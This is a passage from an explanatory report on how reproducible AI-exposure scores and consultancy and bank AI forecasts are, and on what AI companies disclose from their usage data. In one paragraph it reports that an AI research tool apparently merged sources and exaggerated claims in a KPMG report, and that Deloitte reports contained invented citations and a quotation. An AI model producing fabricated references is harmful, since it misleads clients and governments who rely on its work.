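The same 2023 labels can therefore yield either 5.5 million or 74.1 million exposed workers. The new ratings are less sensitive because the models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 and E3, while GPT-4 had put 41% there. This is probably partly because ordinary chatbots now include some of what the 2023 rubric called further software, such as web search and summarising documents of more than 2,000 words.

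Even the direction of the change since 2023 depends on the weight given to E2 and E3. The plain average of the new ratings gives 2.5 times as many exposed workers as the 2023 scores if only E1 counts, but a third fewer if E2 and E3 count in full.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the weight, which is how much a speed-up should count today if it depends on software that nobody has built. Researchers can find out whether a particular tool exists, what it costs and how many people use it, but whether a task without such a tool counts as "exposed" depends on what the score is for. A trade union that wants to know which members AI could affect this year has reason to choose a weight of 0, while a ministry planning degree courses for people who will work until the 2070s has reason to choose 1. The two could therefore report very different scores even if they agreed on every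 fact about AI.

Data on actual AI use could reasonably be expected to reveal the right weight, but estimates from one British study vary too widely to settle it. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared exposure ratings with workers' reports of whether they used AI in their jobs. With the paper's main rater, exposure that required further tools predicted use about a third as strongly as direct exposure, which suggests a weight of 0.34. But the estimates from the nine raters ranged from −0.08 to 2.04, and six of the nine confidence intervals included ½. Replacing ½ with each rater's own estimate hardly improved the prediction of who used AI. Even a precise estimate would only give the weight that best predicted use in Britain in 2023 and 2024, before much of the software existed.

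When a forecast has a date, however, such as one for output in 2034, the forecaster can replace the weight with an estimate of how much of the missing software that firms need will be built and adopted by then. Later data can prove this estimate wrong. A task chain that multiplies half-weighted scores by an adoption rate may count the same obstacle twice, discounting once for the missing software and again for the delay it causes. Readers cannot spot this unless the forecaster states the weight.

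### Rankings are steadier than levels

Other comparisons of raters found much closer agreement than the one by Yin and colleagues. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked how feasible it would be to train AI to do each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and has its attempts scored. Tasks that require a body get a score of zero. For the rest, a model rates eight features, such as how easily someone can verify the result, from 1 to 10. The researchers compared three recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Across occupations, Gemini's scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of each of the other two. The three models' mean scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, so the highest was only 14% above the lowest.

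Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, because about 44% of the tasks score zero for being physical and the models mostly agree on which ones those are. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's comparison with the 2023 scores, the correlation is 0.91 over all tasks but only 0.38 without the physical ones. The 0.97 might also fall if the physical tasks were left out. The similar means are stronger evidence of agreement, because shared zeros do not affect the ratio between the means. These three models agreed far better on the level of exposure than the three that Yin and colleagues used.

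It is unclear whether this result is due to the newer models or to the rubric, which averages eight graded marks instead of asking for one label. Results from Britain suggest that newer models alone are not enough. Henseke and colleagues had nine models, from Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna, rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations. The models agreed fairly well on the order, with pairwise rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, but not on the levels. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

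Mean exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. The count is unstable because many jobs are close to the cut-off, so a modest shift in the average moves them across it together, as with the 100 hypothetical bookkeepers.

Northwestern University quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate", which conflicts with what Henseke and colleagues found. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. The 2023 rubric requires a single label, while Henseke and colleagues asked each model for the probability of all four classes, which preserves small differences between tasks. When they made one of their models choose a single label instead, its new ratings agreed with its earlier ones at only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models.

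Some research needs only a stable ranking of occupations by exposure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. Mouchel and colleagues list this paper among the analyses that still use the 2023 scores. Its finding depends mainly on which occupations are more exposed than others, so it would change little if a rater scored every occupation higher, but could change a lot if a rater ordered them differently.

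Agreement between raters also does not show that the ranking predicts what workers do with AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found in a US survey that exposure scores explain "some, but far from all" of the variation in adoption between occupations and tasks.

### Carrying the disagreement into the result

Henseke and colleagues do not try to choose the best rater. They run each analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings, and report the whole range. For a single summary, they average the nine estimates and combine two kinds of uncertainty with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data:

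total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/9) × variance between the nine estimates

The first term is the usual uncertainty from studying a sample of workers or jobs. The second is zero if all nine models lead to the same estimate, and grows as the estimates diverge.

The choice of rater hardly affects the result for pay. Since 2022, hourly pay in more exposed British occupations has fallen by about 2% relative to less exposed ones, and the estimates from all nine raters' scores are between 1.8% and 2.2%. Disagreement between raters accounts for about a twentieth of the total variance. This consistency does not show that AI caused the relative fall, because the pay gap had begun to narrow before ChatGPT appeared.

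The estimates for job adverts depend on the rater. At first, the scores from all nine raters show a relative fall in new adverts for exposed occupations. But many exposed jobs can be done from home, and demand for those changed after the pandemic for other reasons. Once Henseke and colleagues allowed for this, the estimate was positive and significant with seven raters' scores and slightly negative with the other two. The average, +0.094 with a standard error of 0.069, is not distinguishable from zero. Disagreement between raters accounts for 98% of the variance of that average. If it were ignored, the standard error would be about 0.01 and the result would look conclusive.

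Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their formula has limits. Their nine models are not a random sample of possible raters, so the combined figure is only a rough summary. The formula also cannot detect a mistake that all the raters share. The models have probably learned from much of the same writing about which jobs AI threatens, and averaging more of them would not remove an error they all learned from it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* raises a related doubt about whether a chatbot can accurately assess its own capabilities.

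### Which undisclosed choices would change a headline figure

A headline figure for growth or jobs almost always depends on the level of exposure, so it can change substantially even when the ranking of jobs is stable. Changing the weight given to tasks that need further software can change a count of exposed workers more than tenfold. The choice of model and the required time saving can matter as much. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required saving from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs above the cut-off fell from 29% to 4%, although the order of the jobs stayed nearly the same. The wording of the prompt has a smaller but not negligible effect. When Eloundou and colleagues tried a slightly different prompt with GPT-4, average exposure fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

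Other omissions are mostly harmless. Asking the same model the same question again barely changes the ratings, so leaving out the random seed hides very little. Eloundou and colleagues also found that weighting tasks by their importance to each job did not significantly change their results. Their average exposure at the half weight was 0.30 when people did the rating and 0.34 when GPT-4 did, a modest difference. However, that comparison involves only one model, and the later studies give no reason to expect the same from others.

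How much an undisclosed scoring choice can affect a result depends on the type of figure. A growth estimate from a task chain changes only in proportion to the exposed share, but a count of jobs above a cut-off can change by far more than the average score does. Comparisons between occupations are usually more reliable, but the British job adverts show that they can be unreliable too. The only way to check them is to repeat the analysis with other raters.

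A forecast that states an exposed share of 20% along with its other inputs is at level 2 on the checking scale, even if it gives no details of how tasks were rated. A reader of such a forecast cannot tell whether another model or another weight would have made the share 10% or 40%. To find out, the reader would need the task ratings. Mouchel and colleagues have released theirs with their code.

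## What do consultancies and banks disclose?

Consultancies and banks describe the methods behind their best-known AI forecasts, but each forecast omits at least one number needed to redo the calculation. The forecasts therefore stay at level 1 on the checking scale, although some come much closer to level 2 than others. The simplest way to find what is missing is to try to rebuild the headline figure from the published material.

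### McKinsey's 63 use cases

In June 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. According to the web version of its report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, this is the sum over 63 use cases in 16 business functions. One example is personalised marketing emails, which AI makes cheaper to write and may improve enough to increase sales.

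The web version gives the total and several subtotals. Banking accounts for $200 billion to $340 billion, and retail and consumer goods for $400 billion to $660 billion. About three quarters of the value comes from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. The web version doesn't give the value of each use, or the savings and extra sales behind that value. The average is $41 billion to $70 billion per use, but a reader who thinks personalised emails mostly win customers from competitors cannot tell how much to subtract from the total for them.

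Readers can't rebuild the total any further, but they can check some of the figures around it. McKinsey puts the value of other kinds of AI at $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion and writes that generative AI would add 15 to 40% to that. The 15% is the low estimate for generative AI divided by the high estimate for other AI, and the 40% is the high estimate divided by the low one. Dividing low by low and high by high gives 24% and 25%. The range of 15 to 40% makes sense if the two estimates could be wrong in opposite directions, but 24 to 25% is better if the same assumptions drive both. Readers don't have the assumptions they would need to tell which applies.

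McKinsey also made a broader estimate, based on more than 2,100 work activities in some 850 occupations. After it removed the overlap with the use cases, the total came to $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion. The broader estimate adds $3.5 trillion to both ends of the use-case range, so more than half of the lower total comes from an amount that appears to have no uncertainty. Readers would need to know the size of the overlap to understand why, and to check that the same hour of work isn't counted twice.

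The report's growth estimate is much less well known than its trillion-dollar figures. The report estimates that generative AI will add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2040, provided that people whose work AI takes over move to other work that is at least as productive. For all automation technologies together, the estimate is 0.5 to 3.4 points. Pictet Asset Management's *Surveying forecasts of AI’s economic effects* lists the figures for all technologies in a table about generative AI, and assigns 0.5% to early adoption and 3.4% to late adoption. These two labels are almost certainly reversed, since faster adoption should produce faster growth.

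### McKinsey's automatable hours

Yee and colleagues, who produced McKinsey's $2.9 trillion estimate for the United States, also estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. Agents, their term for any machine that does nonphysical work, could do 44% and robots 13%. Their total for ten European economies was 58%.

A reader can get close to the 44% estimate using the published shares. Nonphysical work makes up about two thirds of US hours, and roughly a third of those hours require social and emotional skills that are mostly beyond AI. That leaves two thirds of two thirds, or 44%. The inputs are so rounded that the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the estimate counts practically all other nonphysical work as automatable, a strong assumption that a reader might want to change.

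The same approach fails for robots. Physical work makes up about 35% of hours, so the 13% means that robots could do a little over a third of it, but a reader can't derive that fraction from the published shares. It depends on McKinsey's ratings of the technology, for which analysts compared what machines can do, including in laboratory demonstrations, with the proficiency that each task requires. A technical appendix adds further results, such as the estimate, cited in NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, that around 70% of caregiving tasks still need human hands. To rebuild the 57%, however, a reader would need the rating of each task.

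Those ratings would also help to explain why McKinsey's figure for the United States is lower than its 2023 estimate, despite more than two years of rapid progress in AI. The 2023 estimate was that existing technology could automate 60 to 70% of working time worldwide. The difference may come from the different mix of jobs in the United States, but McKinsey may also have changed its definitions or become stricter about what counts as automatable. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox*, a 2026 article on the UK, still uses the 60 to 70% and adds that AI has advanced rapidly since.

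### PwC's $15.7 trillion

In 2017 the consultancy PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. The methodology page, PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030*, describes a scoring exercise and a whole-economy model. PwC's sector specialists worked with the German research organisation Fraunhofer to score uses of AI from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- more personalised products
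- higher quality
- greater consistency
- time saved for consumers
- availability of the necessary data

They weighted the scores to get an overall effect on consumption, and separately judged how soon each use would be feasible. The economic model is built on the Global Trade Analysis Project's database, which records how 57 sectors in 140 countries trade with one another.

Outsiders can obtain that database but cannot run the model, because the page omits the scores, the weights and the rule for converting a score into money. If a tool that reads medical scans scores 4 for quality, for example, a reader cannot tell whether that score raises estimated spending on scans by 1% or by 10%. The headline figure could differ several-fold between the two.

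PwC is more forthcoming about a weakness in its baseline, which assumes that technology will keep improving at its historical average rate. That average includes the effects of earlier inventions, such as computers. Suppose technology has normally added one percentage point a year to growth, and that older inventions now add only half a point while AI adds the other half. Growth would then match the baseline. PwC acknowledges that it is very difficult to distinguish this case from one in which AI adds to baseline growth. It therefore asks readers to treat its result as the potential "size of the economic prize" and not as a growth forecast.

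### Goldman Sachs's path to 7% of world GDP

Goldman Sachs's March 2023 report, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues), discloses more than the other three. It is the source of the headline figures of 300 million jobs exposed to automation and a 7% rise in world GDP.

The economists first estimated the share of US work exposed to AI. They chose 13 of O\*NET's 39 general work activities, such as processing information and scheduling, and listed them all in a one-page appendix. O\*NET grades the difficulty of each activity from 1 to 7. The economists assumed that AI could handle anything up to 4, which includes working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They excluded occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work, and found that AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks.

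An outsider could nearly reproduce the 25% figure because O\*NET is public. But the economists don't say exactly how they weighted tasks by importance and complexity, or how much outdoor work excludes an occupation. An outsider could try several versions of each rule and see which ones lead to 25%.

The jobs figure is harder to reproduce because the report does not give the number of workers used to calculate it. After adjusting for the mix of industries in other countries, the economists estimated that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide, which they equate to 300 million full-time jobs. But 300 million is 18% of about 1.7 billion, and more than 3 billion people in the world have work. Counting all of them would have given an estimate closer to 600 million. The economists may have counted only some countries, or left out farm workers, whom they assumed AI would not affect in emerging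 economies.

Hatzius and colleagues estimate that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. They reach this total by adding the labour that AI saves, the higher productivity of workers who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers in their next jobs. They assume that AI displaces 7% of workers and assists another 63%. They also assume that the assisted workers' gains match those in five academic studies of firms that adopted AI. Those gains ranged from 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6.

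One of the report's alternative scenarios, in which AI displaces nobody, can be used to test these inputs. The report's text puts the boost in that scenario at 1.2 points. Presumably 70% of workers would gain from AI, and at the median of 2.6 points each, the boost would be 1.8. A gain of 1.7 points per worker would give 1.2, and 1.7 is what one of the five studies found. However, the report's chart shows a boost of 1.3 for the same scenario, which implies a gain of 1.9 per worker and matches a different study.

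In the main estimate, AI assists only 63% of workers, so a gain of 1.7 points each adds 1.1 points to the total, and a gain of 1.9 adds 1.2. The remaining 0.4 or 0.3 of the 1.5 points must come from the displaced workers. Whether this is reasonable depends on how many of them find jobs and how productive they are in those jobs. The report gives no figures for either, only that "most" find work, in positions that are "only slightly less productive". The 1.5 points can't be rebuilt without these two figures and the exact gain per assisted worker.

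The alternative scenarios also show how much the results depend on the rule that a job is lost once AI can do half of it. In the scenario with much more powerful AI, the exposed share of US work rises only from 25% to 27%, but the productivity boost nearly doubles, from 1.5 to 2.9 points. This is probably because the small increase in exposure pushes many occupations past the halfway mark. Hatzius and colleagues introduce that cut-off as an assumption "for illustration", but their main growth estimate uses the 7% displacement that results from it.

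The final step, which extends the US result to other countries, has the largest gap. It raises global productivity growth by 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to 15%, but the headline figure is 7%, or almost $7 trillion. The economists expect a later effect in emerging economies, and they may have applied the boost only to the countries the bank covers. Either could lower the total, but the report shows no calculation linking the 15% to the 7%.

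| Headline figure | Document | What readers get | What they lack | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | McKinsey, web version | Total and some subtotals | The value of each use case | 1 |
| 57% of US work hours | Yee and colleagues, main report | Shares by type of work | The rating of each task | 1 |
| $15.7 trillion in 2030 | PwC, methodology page | Criteria and type of model | Scores, weights and conversion into money | 1 |
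| 25% of US work tasks | Hatzius and colleagues | Activities and difficulty limit | Weighting rule and limit on outdoor work | 1, close to 2 |
| 300 million jobs | Hatzius and colleagues | Global share of 18% | Number of workers | 1 |
| 7% of world GDP | Hatzius and colleagues | 1.4 points a year for ten years | The step from 15% to 7% | 1 |

The bank could bring all three of its figures to level 2 by adding half a page to its appendix. McKinsey would need to print a table with 63 rows, and PwC would probably need a much longer document.

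Goldman Sachs left the result out of its baseline forecasts in March 2023 because it considered the uncertainty too high, but later included it. Its *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* again starts from about 25% of tasks in advanced economies and forecasts that by 2034 AI will add 0.4 points to US growth, 0.3 points on average in other developed markets and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones. The earlier 1.5 points applies to labour productivity in the decade after widespread adoption begins, while the 0.4 applies to GDP growth by a fixed year, when adoption may still be incomplete. The lower figure therefore does not by itself show that the bank cut its estimate, and comparing the two requires the bank's assumed path of adoption. In Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, Joseph Briggs, an economist who worked on both estimates, says he does not expect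 a large effect on productivity until firms use AI much more in their regular work.

Disclosing who funded a forecast is separate from disclosing how it was made. If a cloud computing company pays a consultancy for a forecast and is named on the cover, readers learn that the funder gains from a high figure. To find out whether the figure is too high, they still need the forecast's inputs, as they would for any other forecast.

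### References that lead to other consultancies

A reader who cannot redo a calculation can check the references instead. In *Easy to read, easier to write*, Mackenzie, Radeljić and Heslinga (2025) reviewed the references in recent consultancy reports on the use of AI in business, policymaking and strategic management. They credit the reports with being quick to appear, easy to obtain and focused on what clients need. But they found the quality of the evidence "often unsatisfactory" because consultancies cited other consultancies' reports and relied on surveys without explaining the survey methods, and because some references were poor or missing.

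Their review covers reports on how organisations use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about growth and jobs forecasts. But some of the same habits appear in McKinsey's work. In the report by Yee and colleagues, two background boxes on advances in AI and on robots have seven notes in total. Four cite other McKinsey publications, and the rest cite Google, the bank Morgan Stanley and an article by the head of Salesforce, which sells AI agents. None of the notes cites an independent source, although none of them supports the 57% itself.

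*The new productivity paradox* is better in this respect. It links to official statistics and academic papers for most of its evidence, including the controlled experiments on AI and productivity. But it gives no reference for McKinsey's own numbers, including the 60 to 70% of hours and the company survey in which about 6% of respondents attribute significant profits to AI. The largest effect in the article comes from a call centre that redesigned its work around AI agents and cut the time to resolve a case by 60 to 90%. The article does not name the centre or give a source.

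Some consultancy reports cite works that do not exist. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* describes two reports that Deloitte wrote for governments. A health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cost C$1.6 million and contained at least four such citations. A report on Australia's welfare system contained three more, along with an invented quotation from a judge, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee. In 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI agents after GPTZero, a company that makes software to detect AI-written text, questioned its citations and case studies. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool merged sources and exaggerated their claims, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*. These cases don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a long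 list of references is little reason to trust a report until someone has opened them, which the governments that paid Deloitte had not done in time.

### What happened when outsiders asked McKinsey for its data

McKinsey's research on diversity is the clearest precedent. In 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023, the firm published studies that found higher profits at companies with more ethnically diverse executives. The accounting professors Green and Hand wanted to replicate these studies for *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* (2024), but McKinsey would not give them the data or even the names of the companies.

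It had, however, published its method in enough detail for Green and Hand to apply it to other companies. McKinsey sorted executives into ethnic groups by their names and photographs, and calculated each company's diversity from the groups' shares:

diversity = 1 − (H − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

N is the number of groups, and H is the sum of the groups' squared shares. The score is 0 if all executives belong to one group and 1 if they are spread evenly across all the groups. With eight groups, a team of ten with eight people from one group and two from another has an H of 0.68 and a score of 0.37.

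Green and Hand identified 7,246 executives at 497 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and classified nearly all of them the same way. They then compared the most diverse quarter of companies with the least diverse quarter. In McKinsey's 2015 study, 61% of the most diverse US companies had profit margins above their industry's median, against 41% of the least diverse. Green and Hand found 54% and 51%, a difference that is not statistically significant. They also tried other measures of diversity and financial performance. Of 40 tests, 37 showed no significant relationship, one showed a positive relationship and two showed a negative one.

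A McKinsey spokesperson responded to an earlier version of Green and Hand's study in RealClearInvestigations' *That Diversity Means Profits Mantra Doesn't Fare Well Under Scrutiny* (2021). The spokesperson said that Green and Hand had defined diversity differently and used a simpler analysis and a much smaller, US-only dataset. Their results were nevertheless "directionally similar", according to the spokesperson. McKinsey's 2020 study covered more companies, 1,036 in 15 countries, but only 322 were American, fewer than in Green and Hand's sample.

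The failed replication does not prove that McKinsey made a mistake. The two studies cover different companies and years, and chance could also explain the gap between their results. McKinsey found a difference of 20 percentage points, and Green and Hand found one of 3. If the samples are treated as independent, the standard error of that 17-point gap is about 12 points, so the two results are not significantly different. Green and Hand could have checked McKinsey's result within weeks by rerunning its test, but they did not have the list of companies, so the disagreement can continue indefinitely.

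They could still raise a more basic objection from the description of the method. In the 2015 study, McKinsey measured profits from 2010 to 2013 and diversity in 2014. Since the profits came first, the result could just as well mean that successful companies later hire more diverse executives. Even a perfect replication would not show that diversity raises profits. Level 1 is enough for this kind of criticism, which concerns the study's design rather than its numbers.

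### What securities law makes banks disclose

Unlike consultancies, banks already have to follow regulators' disclosure rules for much of their research. The Goldman Sachs report ends with one page on method and three pages of legal disclosures.

Regulation AC, a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, requires analysts to certify that a research report reflects their personal views and to disclose whether their pay is tied to those views. Hatzius and colleagues give this certification and add that their bank's business and client relationships did not influence them. The bank also discloses that it pays analysts partly according to its profits, which include investment banking revenue.

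FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has separate rules for research on shares and on bonds. Banks must disclose conflicts of interest, such as a stake in the company they are writing about, and analysts who set a share-price target must explain their valuation method. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2016/958 requires producers of investment recommendations to label their forecasts as forecasts and state the material assumptions behind them.

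These rules mostly do not cover economic commentary. Regulation AC applies to reports that analyse a security or its issuer. FINRA's definition of a report on shares excludes publications limited to commentary on economic, political or market conditions. The EU regulation applies only to texts that recommend or suggest an investment strategy, directly or by implication, which a general growth forecast does not normally do. Goldman Sachs probably attaches the disclosures anyway because it uses the same template for all its research.

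A bank therefore has to explain how it arrived at a target price for one company's shares, but not how it got from 1.4 points a year to 7% of world GDP. The disclosures Goldman Sachs attached cover the analysts' honesty and the bank's interests, which helps readers judge the motives behind the forecast but not check its arithmetic. If the EU's requirement to state material assumptions applied to economic forecasts, the bank would probably have had to publish at least the gain per assisted worker and the share of displaced workers who find jobs.

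### The case for withholding

Consultancies have reasons to keep some information private. Green and Hand speculate that the companies in McKinsey's diversity data were clients and that confidentiality agreements prevented it from naming them. Releasing the data without names might not protect the companies' identities, because anyone could recognise a listed company from its published profits. A consultancy that broke such agreements would soon lose access to client data.

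Other data belong to someone else or are for sale. Yee and colleagues used data from Lightcast, which sells labour-market data, so McKinsey may not be free to publish them. Goldman Sachs offers different levels of service, and certain clients can ask for the data behind its analysts' work. Publishing those data would remove part of what these clients pay for. McKinsey provides its institute's reports free of charge, but the one by Yee and colleagues is still marked "Confidential and proprietary".

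These are good reasons to stay below level 3, where outsiders get the data and code, but much weaker reasons to stay below level 2. The share of displaced workers who find new jobs in Goldman Sachs's forecast and the weights in PwC's index are assumptions the forecasters chose themselves, not clients' secrets. A bank might still want to protect a model that gives it an advantage over competitors, but Goldman Sachs had already published most of the model behind this forecast.

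Producers can also point to the purpose of their work. A manager who reads McKinsey's list of use cases wants to know where to try AI first, and the list can be useful for that even if the global total is wrong by half. McKinsey aims much of this work at executives, and held an online event for them about the 57% estimate. But its institute's stated mission is to inform policy leaders as well as companies, and the 2023 report lists questions for policymakers. Goldman Sachs can make this argument more strongly, because its report is marked for clients only and the bank does not represent that the information in it is accurate or complete. A government that cites the 7% figure is relying on it in a way the bank explicitly warns against.

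Consultancies and banks also sometimes publish views and findings that don't suit them. Goldman Sachs (2024), a research report on AI spending, included the doubts of Acemoglu and of the bank's own analyst Jim Covello alongside Briggs's more optimistic view. McKinsey's article on UK productivity found no meaningful correlation between an industry's exposure to AI and the change in its productivity growth, although it then presented the lack of progress as an opportunity for companies that act.

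Producers' most justified complaint is about how others report their figures. Yee and colleagues write on the first page of their summary that the automatable share of hours "is not a forecast of job losses". The headline of Workplace Insight's *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent* nevertheless presented the study as a claim about US jobs that AI could replace. Other outlets were more careful. Robotics and Automation News (2025) quoted the caveat near the top of its article, and Lichtenberg's (2025) *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job* put it in the headline. For the 2023 estimate, the headline of Gordon and Murray's (2023) *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* used only the top of the range, while McKinsey's web version gives both ends every time it states the total.

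## What do AI companies disclose about their own economic data?

Companies that run AI models keep records of what people use the models for, and nobody else can collect these records. They could show whether workers use AI for the tasks it can do according to exposure scores. Surveys are the main alternative, but, as Yin and Ogut note, they often reach too few workers to give rates for detailed occupations.

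Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published economic studies based on their records. They keep the conversations themselves private because these contain customers' personal and business information. Outsiders therefore have to accept how each company sorts conversations into tasks or occupations.

### What each company releases

Anthropic publishes the most detail. Its Economic Index is a series of datasets on the O\*NET tasks for which people use its chatbot Claude. Yin and Ogut count five releases, covering December 2024 to February 2026. A classifier assigns each conversation to the closest O\*NET task description. The last three releases separate people who use the Claude app from firms that connect their own software to Claude. Anyone can download and analyze the totals, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether a conversation was assigned to the right task.

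Survey evidence suggests that this sorting is rough. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick and colleagues, who found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations had been assigned to the task of editing written materials or documents, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include this task. The top 5% of tasks account for 57% of AI use in chat records, but 19% in workers' own reports.

Microsoft's study scores each detailed occupation from 0 to 1 on how well AI applies to it, based on about 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations from 2024. Outsiders can use the scores in their own research but cannot reproduce them.

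OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT use is less detailed about occupations. In the table Yin and Ogut made from it, 22 groups of occupations share only five values, from 40% to 57%, which appear to be the percentage of each group's messages that concern work. A researcher cannot use them to compare accountants with financial analysts, for example.

OpenAI's GDPval, also from September 2025, tests models on work tasks and uses no customer records. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compared a model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work was judged at least as good as the expert's. A score of 50% doesn't mean the model could do half of the job, because each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, which someone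 at work would have to prepare first. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, so outsiders can run any model on those and recruit new judges.

| Figure | What outsiders get | What the company keeps | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use by task | Totals for each task | Conversations | 1 |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | Scores for each task and job | Conversations | 2, close to 3 |
| Microsoft's Copilot scores | Scores for each occupation | Conversations | 1 |
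| ChatGPT use by occupation | Percentages for broad groups | Conversations and detailed results | 1 |
| GDPval scores | 220 tasks | 1,100 tasks | 2 for the published tasks |

Microsoft's usage figures are much more useful to other researchers than OpenAI's, but both are at level 1 because a detailed table of results can be as hard to check as a single percentage.

### How Anthropic measures observed exposure

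Observed exposure is Anthropic's attempt to find out how much of the work that AI could speed up is already being automated. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculate it in four steps:

1. They look up the task's rating in the 2023 exposure scores. If the rating is zero, the task counts as zero, no matter how often people use Claude for it.
2. They check whether the task has enough work-related use in Anthropic's data. The minimum is 100 observations, a number that the main text does not give. Below it, the task also counts as zero.
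3. They give full weight to use that is fully automated and half weight to use in which a person works with Claude.
4. They average over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

Suppose an occupation has four tasks that take equal time. Claude does the first automatically and helps people with the second, and both have plenty of use. The third has 80 observations, which is below the minimum, and the fourth has 5,000 but was rated zero in 2023. The first task counts as 1, the second as ½ and the other two as 0, so observed exposure is 37.5%. If people work with Claude on the last two tasks, either lowering the minimum to 50 observations or removing the 2023 filter would alone raise the result to 50%.

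A fixed minimum makes the measure depend on how many conversations Anthropic samples. If the company doubled its sample, more tasks would pass 100 observations even if nobody had changed how they work. This affects the finding that 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no exposure. Lifeguards may well have almost none, but for a small office occupation a zero could just mean that few of its members use Claude.

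Counting use that involves people at half the weight of automated use is also a judgement, and it can nearly double or halve a result. Massenkoff and McCrory report that Claude covers 33% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while the 2023 scores put 94% within reach of AI. The 33% would mean that about a third of the work passes the minimum if all the covered use were automated, or about two thirds if people were involved in all of it. They acknowledge that every step involves judgement calls, and report that the ranking of jobs hardly changes under many alternatives. The level can change much more, as with other exposure scores.

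### Why usage cannot fully test the 2023 scores

Before applying the filter, Massenkoff and McCrory compared Claude use with the 2023 ratings. They found that 68% of use was for tasks rated as ones a chatbot alone could speed up, and only 3% was for tasks rated as unexposed. Yin and Ogut say these were GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 had put about 15% of all tasks in the first group and roughly 44% in the second. The ratings therefore contain information about where people use AI.

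The comparison is still weaker than it looks. The classifier assigns each conversation to the nearest available task, and if it tends to pick general tasks such as editing text, which chatbots do well, some of the agreement comes from how conversations are assigned. In addition, many Claude users are programmers, whose work has high ratings. And a conversation about a task doesn't show that AI halved the time it took without lowering the quality, which is the criterion in the 2023 rubric.

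The filter makes observed exposure even less suitable as a test. A rater may have called a task exposed when AI can't speed it up, or unexposed when it can. Usage data could reveal the second kind of mistake, because people would be using AI for a task rated zero. But the filter sets observed exposure to zero for all such tasks, which hides the mistake. This should happen more often as AI improves, because the ratings describe what models could do in early 2023.

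Low usage doesn't reliably reveal the first kind of mistake either. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills, which has a 2023 score of fully exposed. They have never observed Claude doing this task, but they think the rating is correct, since law, software or habit could be preventing people from using Claude for it. A rating can therefore be correct even when observed exposure is zero.

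The filter has a reasonable purpose, since it removes conversations that the classifier probably put under the wrong task. Some of the 3% may be misclassified in this way. Outsiders can at least remove the filter and recalculate, because the 2023 ratings and Anthropic's task totals are both public.

### The same study with different users

Yin and Ogut tested how much a researcher's results depend on whose usage records they have. They used 13.1 million observations of workers from US census survey data for 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with more AI exposure. They then repeated the analysis, changing only the usage records behind the exposure scores.

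The paper's own table shows that the reported 1.9-fold difference between platforms is the difference between two releases of data from the Claude app. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation goes with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the first release and 0.22 points in the February 2026 release. The best comparison between companies uses Microsoft's data from 2024, which gives a fall of 0.19 points, about 1.6 times the estimate from the first Claude release. The date of the data therefore matters at least as much as the company that supplied it. The differences are also only barely larger than chance would produce. A test of whether all the estimates could be equal rejects equality for wages and labour-force participation, but not quite for employment.

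Yin and Ogut's other main result is that Anthropic's consumer and enterprise data give employment estimates of opposite sign. When they used each in a version of observed exposure, the consumer data gave falls in employment of 0.08 to 0.10 points and the enterprise data gave rises of 0.02 to 0.06, though none of the three rises is statistically distinguishable from zero. When they used the plain conversation shares instead, the enterprise data also gave clear falls, of 0.14 and 0.15 points. So the difference in sign depends on how the score is built as well as on who the users are.

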